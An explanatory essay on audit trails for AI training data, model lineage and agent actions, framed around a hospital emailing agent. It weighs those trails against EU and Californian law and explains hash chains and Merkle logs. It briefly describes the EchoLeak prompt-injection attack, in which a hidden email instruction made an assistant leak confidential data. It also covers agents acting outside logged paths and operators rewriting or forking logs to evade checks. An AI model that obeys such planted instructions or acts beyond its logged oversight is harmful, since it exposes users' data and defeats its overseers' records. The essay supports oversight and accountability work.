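# Audit trails for AI training, data and agents, and how they can protect privacy

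## What an AI audit trail records and whom it exposes

An AI audit trail is a record of the data behind a model, the steps taken to build it, the versions put into use or the actions it took. An organisation keeps this record so that someone else can check it later. Many organisations that use AI don't keep one. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes firms that cannot work out, after a mistake, which version of a model was live or who approved its release, because the information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. The paper proposes a single chronological record of technical events and human decisions, built so that later changes or deletions can be detected.

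An audit trail may itself contain information that people had reason to keep private. In a hypothetical example, a hospital with one million patient notes buys a general-purpose language model from an outside company. The hospital trains the model further on those notes, a step called fine-tuning, until the model writes good clinical summaries. The hospital then connects the model to email, which makes it an agent, a system that acts as well as producing text. When a patient goes home, the agent writes a summary and emails it to the doctor who referred the patient.

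### Three kinds of record

The hospital's record of its training data covers where the notes came from, what restrictions apply to them, how staff filtered them, which version of the collection went into training and who authorised its use. A patient who refused research use of her file will want to know whether her note was among the million notes. A data protection regulator will ask the same about everyone who refused. Publishers may ask the company that supplied the original model whether it trained on their books.

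Model lineage is the chain from source data through training and fine-tuning to the deployed model. For the hospital, it starts with the exact name, version and licence of the model it bought. It then covers the fine-tuning run (dataset version, code version, settings), the test results and the sign-off, and ends with the prompts and settings in force on any given day. Ojewale and colleagues sketch a similar case. A patient safety office notices that follow-up of abnormal lab results is repeatedly late, often when the clinician had used an AI assistant to draft the visit note. The investigators need to know which version of the assistant was running during those visits, which prompt templates it used and how they changed, how often clinicians accepted its drafts almost unedited, and what approvals were given for expanding its use beyond a small pilot.

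Records of agent actions are the largest. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an activity log should hold: the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, its replies and actions, and details such as timestamps. The paper uses EchoLeak to show why so much is needed. This since-fixed flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot meant that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack, but finding out why the assistant complied would require the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning. An agent that handles a hospital's mail could face the same attack.

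People need different parts of an audit trail. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that developers need detailed traces and auditors need permissions and policy versions, while an affected outsider may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. For example, a patient whose summary went to the wrong address doesn't need the full log, and giving it to her would expose information about the other patients in it.

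### Four questions an auditor may ask

The question of **integrity**, whether anyone has changed the record, has the most mature answers, but people often overestimate what those answers prove. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) protected a coding agent's log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later edit breaks the chain. They then made the agent's own software write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain correctly passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote them.

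An agent's log may be incomplete even if it passes every check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example that could also apply to the hospital. A firm's agent sends documents by email. Its signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which all external mail must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

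Zhao and colleagues also prove that better signatures cannot close this gap. Suppose the operator writes all the records and every action obeyed the rules. The records would be identical if the agent had also taken one forbidden action and the operator had left it out. The auditor must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "everything complied" would be false in the second, so a sound auditor can never reach that verdict from those records alone.

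The proof assumes an operator who may leave things out, but omissions also happen without bad intent. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, unmodified, and on 19 of 28 runs with one model its records lacked tool calls that the model had made. The software had rejected certain replies, such as those with several calls at once, and had logged neither the reply nor the rejection. The researchers found the gaps because they kept a second record of the run outside the agent's software. Comparing such a record with the agent's own caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. For the hospital's emails, the mail gateway can provide the second record. Numbering the entries also helps. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging multi-agent systems, uses sequence numbers so that a dropped entry leaves a visible gap, though only on channels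 that the system monitors.

**Correct computation** means that the stated program really ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this computational integrity and notes that it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they claim. At the hospital, someone might question whether the deployed model really came from those million notes and that training program, or whether another dataset was secretly used. Even a flawless log of the training plan would not settle this. A proof that the program ran correctly on the notes would, in turn, still be valid if the notes themselves were wrong.

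**Compliance** means that the agent obeyed a rule, but rules are often too vague to test. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can test a rule such as "A person approves every external email" until the operator has fixed the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and how the auditor will decide. For example, the hospital might commit to the claim that, in March, every summary the agent emailed went to the referring doctor named in the patient's chart, under a permission that a clinician had granted beforehand.

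One clear exception refutes such a claim. In the case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, a user had clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions had no permission on record for that email, so the email broke the policy. Confirming the claim takes far more evidence, because the auditor has to account for every email in the period. This method cannot check some rules at all. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a promise to disclose "no identifying information". Patients would probably care about that promise more than any other, but checking it depends on the meaning of the text and not on any field in a log.

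### Whose secrets the records hold

An audit trail can expose the people in the training data. Ezell and colleagues note that training sets may include personal information and that models can later repeat what they have memorised. If the audit trail stores its own copy of the notes, they can leak from there too. Removing names only partly solves the problem because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns, attackers can still recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Sometimes the fact that a person's data was used is itself sensitive. If the hospital had trained only on notes from its HIV clinic, proof that a patient's note was in the set would reveal the diagnosis.

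Logs of agent actions expose the system's users and also people who never used it. A logged discharge email names the patient and the referring doctor and may mention a relative, and the model's reasoning may repeat the diagnosis several times. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls a complete log a high-value target because it can hold the whole task, the reasoning, the personal data the agent looked up and details of its access rights. Logs also expose staff, since a count of how often each clinician accepted a draft unedited helps a safety investigation but can also be used to judge the clinician's performance.

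Raw logs can reveal a developer's trade secrets, such as the mixture of training data, the training settings and the code around the model, so Ojewale and colleagues expect companies to refuse to share the logs. They suggest that suppliers instead publish signed pointers, each containing a reference to a log entry, a few harmless fields such as the model version, and fingerprints of the underlying files. The hospital's auditor could then confirm that the model in use is the one the supplier recorded, without seeing how the supplier made it.

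Security-sensitive details are a separate matter because releasing them would hurt the public more than the company. If the hospital published its exact rules for screening incoming mail for malicious instructions, it would help attackers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers already withhold parts of their analyses of chemical, biological and nuclear misuse for security reasons.

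Trade secrets and patients' privacy need different handling, because a company can choose to show its own secrets to an auditor who signs a nondisclosure agreement but is not free to share a patient's diagnosis the same way.

### Hashes, salts, signatures and commitments

Most techniques for checking a record without reading it rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). The same input always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the hospital gives an auditor the hash of a note today, the auditor can check next year whether the note the hospital produces is the same one.

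A log that stores hashes in place of patient data may protect very little. A hash function can't be reversed, but an attacker can hash every possible value and see which one matches. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Selective Disclosure Mechanics* gives the example of a hashed age, which takes at most 83 guesses if the age is between 18 and 100. A hashed test result that can only be "positive" or "negative" takes at most two.

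The hospital can prevent this by mixing a salt, a secret random value, into the data before hashing. With a 128-bit salt, the attacker would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 values for every guess at the content. Each item needs its own salt, because revealing a shared one would expose the other items to guessing.

A digital signature ties data to whoever issued it. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. The hospital can still sign a false log, but the signature stops it from later denying that it issued the log. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, is a published internet standard for digital credentials in which the issuer signs salted hashes instead of the actual values, so that the holder can reveal some values and keep the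 rest hidden.

A salted hash can also serve as a commitment, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. For a note *m* and a salt *r* of fixed length, the hospital computes

C = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two pieces end to end. It hands over C now and can open the commitment later by revealing *r* and *m*, and the auditor recomputes the hash to see that it matches. Two properties matter:

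- **Binding.** The hospital cannot open C as a different note. It would need another note and salt with the same hash, which nobody can find in practice.
- **Hiding.** Without the salt, C gives an outsider no practical way to learn anything about the note, or even to test a guess.

Binding protects the auditor and hiding protects the patient. Neither helps if the note was false when the hospital committed to it.

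### Merkle trees

A million notes would need a million commitments, or 32 megabytes of them. A Merkle tree reduces these to a single hash of 32 bytes, the Merkle root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an exact definition, which they wrote for public logs of website certificates. Each entry gets a hash of its own, called a leaf. Neighbouring hashes then go through the hash function in pairs, the results go through in pairs again, and so on until one hash is left. (A fixed byte in front of the data, 0 for leaves and 1 for everything above them, prevents anyone from passing off a hash from the middle of the tree as an entry.)

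If four notes have leaf hashes a, b, c and d, the root, written without the extra bytes, is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)). To show that the third note belongs to the list, the hospital supplies the note, its salt, and the hashes d and H(a, b). The auditor computes c from the note and salt, hashes it with d, hashes H(a, b) with the result, and compares the outcome with the root.

The proof grows by one hash each time the list doubles. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 places, enough for the hospital's million notes, so the hospital can prove that a note is on the list with at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Two million notes would take at most 672 bytes. A patient who asks whether her note went into the collection can check the answer herself, and the other 999,999 notes stay hidden. The hospital still needs to salt the entries, because one of the 20 hashes usually comes directly from the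 neighbouring entry. Without salts, she could use that hash to test guesses about another patient's note.

The hospital has to hand over the root before any dispute begins, for instance by sending a signed and dated copy to a regulator. Otherwise it could quietly build a new tree. Even with the root handed over, the tree shows only that the committed notes are unchanged. The hospital could still commit to 900,000 notes and train on a million. This kind of tree also offers no short proof that a note is absent, which is what the patient who refused would most want. Searches have a similar weakness. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that a log operator who returns ten matching entries when twenty exist will pass the membership check on each of the ten.

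### Why neither publication nor trust is enough

Publishing all of the hospital's notes, training settings, model and logs would violate the privacy of a million patients. It also wouldn't settle the audit, since a log with a missing email would still be incomplete. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency is not a sufficient basis for trust in the most advanced AI companies, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

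Relying on the developer's word also fails, because the people who judge whether a system is safe to release work for the company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies check "their own homework" has worked poorly in other industries. The software doesn't provide an independent check by default. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

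Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors deep and secure access to confidential material, much as companies already open their books to financial auditors. Users, investors, insurers and policymakers could then rely on the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence. But at the hospital the evidence is the patients' notes, so an audit would let one more stranger read them.

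## Laws that require records, publication and erasure

A hospital in the European Union has to obey two laws about its records. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires organisations to document certain AI systems and log what those systems do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires them to hold no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. California requires a public description of a model's training data, and the AI company xAI is challenging that requirement in court.

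### What the AI Act requires

Most of the Act's record-keeping duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants or triaging emergency patients. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that Annex I covers and that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Software that only summarises notes and emails them probably falls outside both groups. If the hospital's agent also recommended treatment, it could count as a medical device and so as high-risk. If it did, the hospital would be both the system's provider, because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name, and its deployer, because it uses the system.

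Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the wording, which gives the log three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. That log must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. It need not include the faces of people who matched nothing. Every other provider has to work out which events are relevant, so the hospital must decide for itself whether to log the text of an email.

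*Article 19* (activemind.legal) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both rules apply only to logs under the organisation's control.

The technical documentation required by Article 11 and Annex IV describes how the provider built and tested the system, including where the training data came from and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned it. Article 18 requires the provider to keep this documentation for ten years. Because the documentation describes the patient notes but does not have to contain them, this long period is easier to justify than it would be for logs.

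Suppliers of general-purpose models, such as the language model the hospital bought, have separate duties. Under Article 53(1)(d), they must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Suppliers use it to report general facts about the model, the size of its training data in broad ranges, and the sources of that data: public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, they name the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower threshold for small companies. They also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. A newspaper could learn from the summary that its website was a large source, but not which articles the supplier used. The hospital's million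 notes would not appear, because the hospital added them later.

Authorities can see much more than the public. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives them access to a high-risk system's training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Article 78 requires them to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need and delete it afterwards.

| Record or duty | Article | Who sees the record | Applies from |
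|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | 12, 19, 26(6) | Provider, deployer, authorities on request | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 11, 18 | Provider, assessors, authorities | The same dates |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Everyone | 2 August 2025; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Confidentiality | 78 | (binds the authorities) | 2 August 2025 |

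The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Annex III systems had been due to comply by 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed the rules, largely because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists two missed deadlines for the standards and only one finished standard, on quality management. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026.

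The logging duty may never apply to some systems. If the hospital lawfully puts its agent into service before August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply only once it significantly changes the agent's design. Systems intended for public authorities, perhaps including public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The European Union's omnibus also sets rules for handling business secrets when the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, brings a case against a company. The accused company can see the file on negotiated terms that protect other firms' secrets, and the AI Office sets the terms if the parties cannot agree. The AI Office may still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, so Article 78 strongly protects a developer's secrets but does not guarantee that they stay confidential.

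### What the GDPR requires

Two principles in Article 5 of the GDPR matter most for an audit trail. Data minimisation means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. Storage limitation means that an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. Health data gets extra protection under Article 9.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The most important exception for logs, Article 17(3)(b), applies to the extent that an organisation needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law. Another exception covers data needed for legal claims. A court may also order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete, as happened with ChatGPT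 conversations in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

Article 30 of the GDPR also requires organisations to keep a register of how they process personal data. IAPP's *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a comparison by an association of privacy professionals, pairs this requirement with the AI Act's logging duties. The register contains descriptions such as "discharge summaries, sent to referring doctors", so it exposes far less than a log of individual emails.

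Data minimisation can even involve keeping better records of training data. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers who scrape the web define in advance what they will collect, keep an inventory, filter out certain kinds of data and timestamp what remains. These steps leave developers with less personal data and a clearer record of where it came from.

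### One log entry under both laws

Suppose the hospital's agent writes this entry after the high-risk rules have begun to apply to it:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 March 2029, 14:02 |
| Model version | discharge-7.3 |
| Action | Email sent, approved by Dr Novak |
| Patient | No. 448213 |
| Recipient | Dr Lind |
| Message | 400-word summary, including treatment for HIV |

In May 2029 the patient asks the hospital to erase the entry. The six-month minimum runs until 4 September. The hospital can refuse to erase the time, the model version, the action and the recipient, because without them it could not trace a faulty version or find out who received a wrong summary. It can probably keep the patient number too, since it would need to know whom to warn. The exception for legal obligations covers these fields at least until September.

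Keeping the message in the log is harder to justify. The exception covers only what the hospital needs to comply, and Article 12 does not require a log to contain the full text of a system's output. The hospital probably has the summary in the patient's medical file already, under separate rules on medical records. A second copy in the log might help investigators if someone altered the file, but the hospital would have to show that it needed a readable copy for that. It could log a salted hash of the message instead, although European regulators may treat the hash as personal data too.

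After September the hospital has a weaker case for keeping the entry. Six months is a minimum, and Article 19 allows a longer period if it suits the system's purpose. One argument for a longer period is that some harm from a wrong summary could take years to appear. But storage limitation is meant to stop organisations from keeping personal data just because it might be useful one day. The hospital would need to set a period in advance and explain it. It might keep the model version for years but remove the patient number much sooner.

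The two laws also defer to each other. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse erasure if another law obliges it to keep the data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular" the law on personal data. The omnibus did not resolve this, because the amended Article 2(7) repeats that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two specific provisions. A sensible reading is that the AI Act justifies keeping a log for six months and the GDPR limits what goes into it, but neither text states this explicitly.

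In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board takes a similar view of the Digital Services Act, which obliges online platforms to protect children. It accepts that this duty can be a legal basis for processing personal data if the processing is necessary and proportionate and the platform can demonstrate this. A platform may therefore check a user's age, but it should not permanently store the result on the basis of that duty alone. By the same reasoning, a duty to log would not justify logging everything or keeping the logs forever.

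The exception also depends on the logging duty being in force. A hospital that logs its agent's emails in December 2026 cannot rely on Article 12, which does not apply yet and may never apply if the agent only writes summaries. It would need another justification, such as national rules on medical records or its duty to keep patient data secure. The postponement has left careful organisations with less legal justification for the logs they already keep. The same problem affects logs that go beyond the legal minimum, such as the full record of prompts and reasoning that Ezell and colleagues recommend for investigating incidents.

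Legislators can require organisations to keep a record but delete the data behind it. The omnibus does this in its new Article 4a, which lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in AI systems when no alternative would work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must keep a written explanation of why they needed the data. A later auditor can read the explanation but cannot rerun the test on the same data.

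### The missing joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026), which the EDPB wrote with the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), said the guidelines would appear later in the year. In June, Roccia's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that a draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year.

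The guidelines do not seem to have appeared by early December. Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a round-up of November's developments published on 3 December 2026, covers several new proposals and standards but does not mention them. It is also unclear how much the guidelines will help with logs. Roccia quotes an EDPB legal officer who listed transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as topics. Logs could come under accountability, but the officer did not mention them. The IAPP comparison notes that personal data in logs can complicate people's rights to see, correct and erase it, but offers no solution.

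The GDPR may change in the meantime. A second proposal, the Digital Omnibus, was still going through the legislature in late October, according to *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026).

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites before they release a system, or a substantial update to one, to Californians. It reaches back to systems released since 1 January 2022. The summary has to cover twelve topics:

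1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
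9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Fine-tuning can count as a substantial update, so someone who adapts another company's model may have to publish a summary too. The hospital would not have to, because the statute covers systems for members of the public and defines that term to exclude a hospital's medical staff. The statute also exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems, but not small companies.

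AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so. The statute also doesn't require developers to provide evidence for what they say about their datasets, so readers cannot check those statements against the data.

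### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short summary that, by its own account, gave away no trade secrets. It then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. The judge did accept that xAI had the right to sue, since it wanted to disclose no more than it already had and the state would not rule out enforcement.

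**Trade secrets.** The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI argues that its choice of data is a trade secret and therefore property, and that publication destroys it. Its complaint argues that "these datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). In its appeal, xAI also argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources.

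The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of the order, xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they differed meaningfully in size from its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. It had also acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. On appeal, California argues that the law requires high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. This part of the ruling could change with better evidence. Courts can receive trade secrets under seal, so xAI could describe its datasets to the judge without showing them to its rivals.

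**Free speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. Much depends on which test a court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which gets less protection.

Judge Bernal noted that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public rather than report to the government. Under recent precedent, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to such a requirement unless it concerns commercial speech. The judge decided that this one probably does, because the summaries help people choose between AI products. California therefore had to meet an intermediate test, which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. PPC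 Land reports that the judge thought it "strained credulity" to claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary, but found too little evidence to decide whether the law goes further than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, which was not enough for an injunction.

xAI argues that the law is too vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended, so companies cannot know when they have disclosed enough. The judge observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and held that an open-ended list can still give fair warning. It is unclear whether a developer must also describe the data behind a model it licensed from someone else. The judge left that question open because xAI had not alleged that it used such a model. It could be the most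 important question for a company that builds on another's model, as the hospital did.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question exposes a weakness in the state's position. If a summary is lawful because it is high-level, a more useful and more detailed one might not be. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in effect. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so even a ruling for xAI would not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

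### What the published summaries contain

The summaries so far contain little detail. OpenAI's lists broad sources of data for all its systems: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives around 2018 as the start of collection. xAI's also lists broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material. As Popular AI points out, an illustrator checking whether Grok trained on a particular drawing might find a source and a period to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

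Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls such disclosures vague and ineffective, and argues that more detail of the same kind would not help much. A list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why it is there, who decided, or what the developer left out. Orr gives the example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Leading AI companies run their own, and outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. A company could accurately summarise its data as "publicly available internet data" whichever choices it made.

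Orr also argues that people usually write documentation after the fact and turn a messy series of decisions into a tidy story. This is a good argument for audit trails that record decisions as people make them. If the hospital's staff excluded notes from its psychiatric ward, an entry made that day, stating the reason and naming the person responsible, would be worth more than a paragraph written for a regulator two years later.

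Orr's criticism applies more to the companies' summaries than to the statute, which requires developers to explain how the data serves the system's purpose and why they processed it. Fuller explanations would address part of the criticism, but they would also reveal more of what companies regard as trade secrets, since a rival could learn more from the reasons behind a dataset than from a list of its sources. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits also encourage developers to disclose less about their data. A precise summary could help a publisher prove its case.

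### The dispute over AB 412

In 2025, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412, a bill to require detail that AB 2013 does not. As introduced, it would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used for training and to answer copyright owners who asked about their own works. Supporters argued that authors and artists cannot license their work, or sue over its use, if they cannot find out who used it.

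The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that developers could not realistically identify every registered work in a large collection of web pages. A page rarely states who owns each picture and paragraph on it. The group warned that the cost would be ruinous for small developers and would strengthen the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and licences.

Publishing a hash of every work in the training data would solve only part of this problem. A novelist could hash her own book and look for a match, but a different edition or different line breaks would change the hash, so the lack of a match would be weak evidence that her book wasn't used. Rivals could also gradually reconstruct the developer's list by hashing works they guessed were on it. Adding a secret salt (random data) to each work before hashing would prevent this, but the novelist would then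 have to ask the developer to check for her.

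## Logs that reveal tampering but allow erasure

The hospital may have to delete the text of an email from its log after two months and the patient's number a few months later. A tamper-evident log, in which anyone can detect a later change or deletion, seems to prevent this. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), which describes a system for supervising business agents, notes that these logs collect the most heavily regulated data in the part of a system that is hardest to change. Most solutions keep the readable content out of the log and instead store a value that the hospital can later make meaningless.

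### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The software stores each entry with a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

Here h₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose entry 2 records an email to the wrong doctor, and an employee later changes the doctor's name. An auditor who recomputes h₂ gets a different value from the stored one. If the employee replaces h₂ as well, h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

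*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a chain of this kind. aiAuthZ is a gateway that checks who asked for an action and whether that person may ask for it before an agent acts. Each row of its log also has a sequence number. The checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first missing number, wrong link or altered row.

A chain can't reveal changes to its last entry, because no entry follows it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested this in a logging system for agents that run for hours or days. They tried an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone exposed all of these changes except those at the last entry. When the software also computed a Merkle root over each batch of 100 entries, the checks caught all twenty.

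### Merkle-tree logs

If an auditor holds only the latest hash in a hash chain, checking one entry requires every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree avoids this because its proof that an entry is included needs only a few hashes.

Certificate Transparency has used such trees at large scale since 2013. Browsers recognise a website by its certificate, which a certificate authority issues. In 2011 attackers broke into one authority, DigiNotar, which prompted engineers to design public logs of every certificate issued. Chrome, Safari and Firefox now reject certificates without signed promises from log operators to include them in the logs. Website owners search the logs for certificates they never requested.

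The operator of each log regularly signs its size and current root. The operator also has to be able to show that the log has only grown, and does so with a consistency proof. Suppose an auditor saved the root of a log when it had four entries:

R₄ = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

The log now has six entries, and its root is

R₆ = H(R₄, H(e, f))

The operator sends the auditor one hash, H(e, f). The auditor combines it with the saved R₄ and checks that the result is R₆. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to R₄, and nobody could find a hash for the right half that combined with R₄ to give R₆. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old size isn't a power of two, but for a log of a million entries it never needs more than 21, or 672 bytes.

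Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six cases, the operator promised to include a certificate but never did. In four others, the operator mistakenly signed roots that contradicted each other. One of these operators had reused a test log's key, and another had connected a test system to the storage of two live logs. The fourth case followed an outage at Venafi's storage provider, as the company explained in a 2017 mailing-list thread, *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*. Ayer attributes two other failures to cosmic rays, which can flip a single bit in a computer's memory.

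A failed check is therefore evidence that something went wrong, but not that anyone cheated. Websites can keep working after the loss of a log because browsers generally require promises from at least two logs. A hospital with a single log would have no such backup, and a random error could leave it unable to prove anything about the affected entries. Ayer recommends that a log's software confirm an entry only after it has signed and stored the new root. The hospital's software should follow the same rule before reporting an email as logged.

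### Rewriting the whole log

Neither structure reveals tampering by someone who controls the whole log. An administrator with full access could change the doctor's name in entry 2, recompute every later hash within seconds, and leave a log that passes every check. Kodathala acknowledges that such a rewrite is detectable only if the operator has already given the latest hash to an outsider, which is called anchoring. If the hospital sends its root to a regulator every evening, an intruder can rewrite today's entries without detection, but not yesterday's.

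In *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, the operator sends a Merkle root to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. If the service is "qualified" under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic signatures and related services, the law presumes that the stamped data is intact, so the hospital might not have to prove this in court. *Mandato* also says that an auditor could verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. That can only be true of entries that reached the log, since a timestamp can't show that the software failed to record an email.

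Bindschaedler and colleagues instead post the roots to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. They measured the computing work on a test network and applied assumed fees. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, the estimated cost was $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one entry a second, an intruder could rewrite roughly the last 100 seconds of the log. Batches of 1,000 would cut the $2.30 to 23 cents but let an intruder rewrite about the last 17 minutes. An operator could also delay posting a root to gain more time to rewrite entries, so someone has to watch for late roots.

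The blockchain is most useful to organisations that have not agreed on a neutral third party in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for those that have agreed on one. The hospital is probably in the second group, because it already has a regulator and known auditors.

### Showing two readers different logs

An operator can also keep two versions of a log. Suppose the hospital shows its regulator 5,000 entries and shows a patient's lawyer a version that leaves out one misdirected email. Each version has valid hashes, a valid root and a valid signature, so the regulator and the lawyer would each find nothing wrong.

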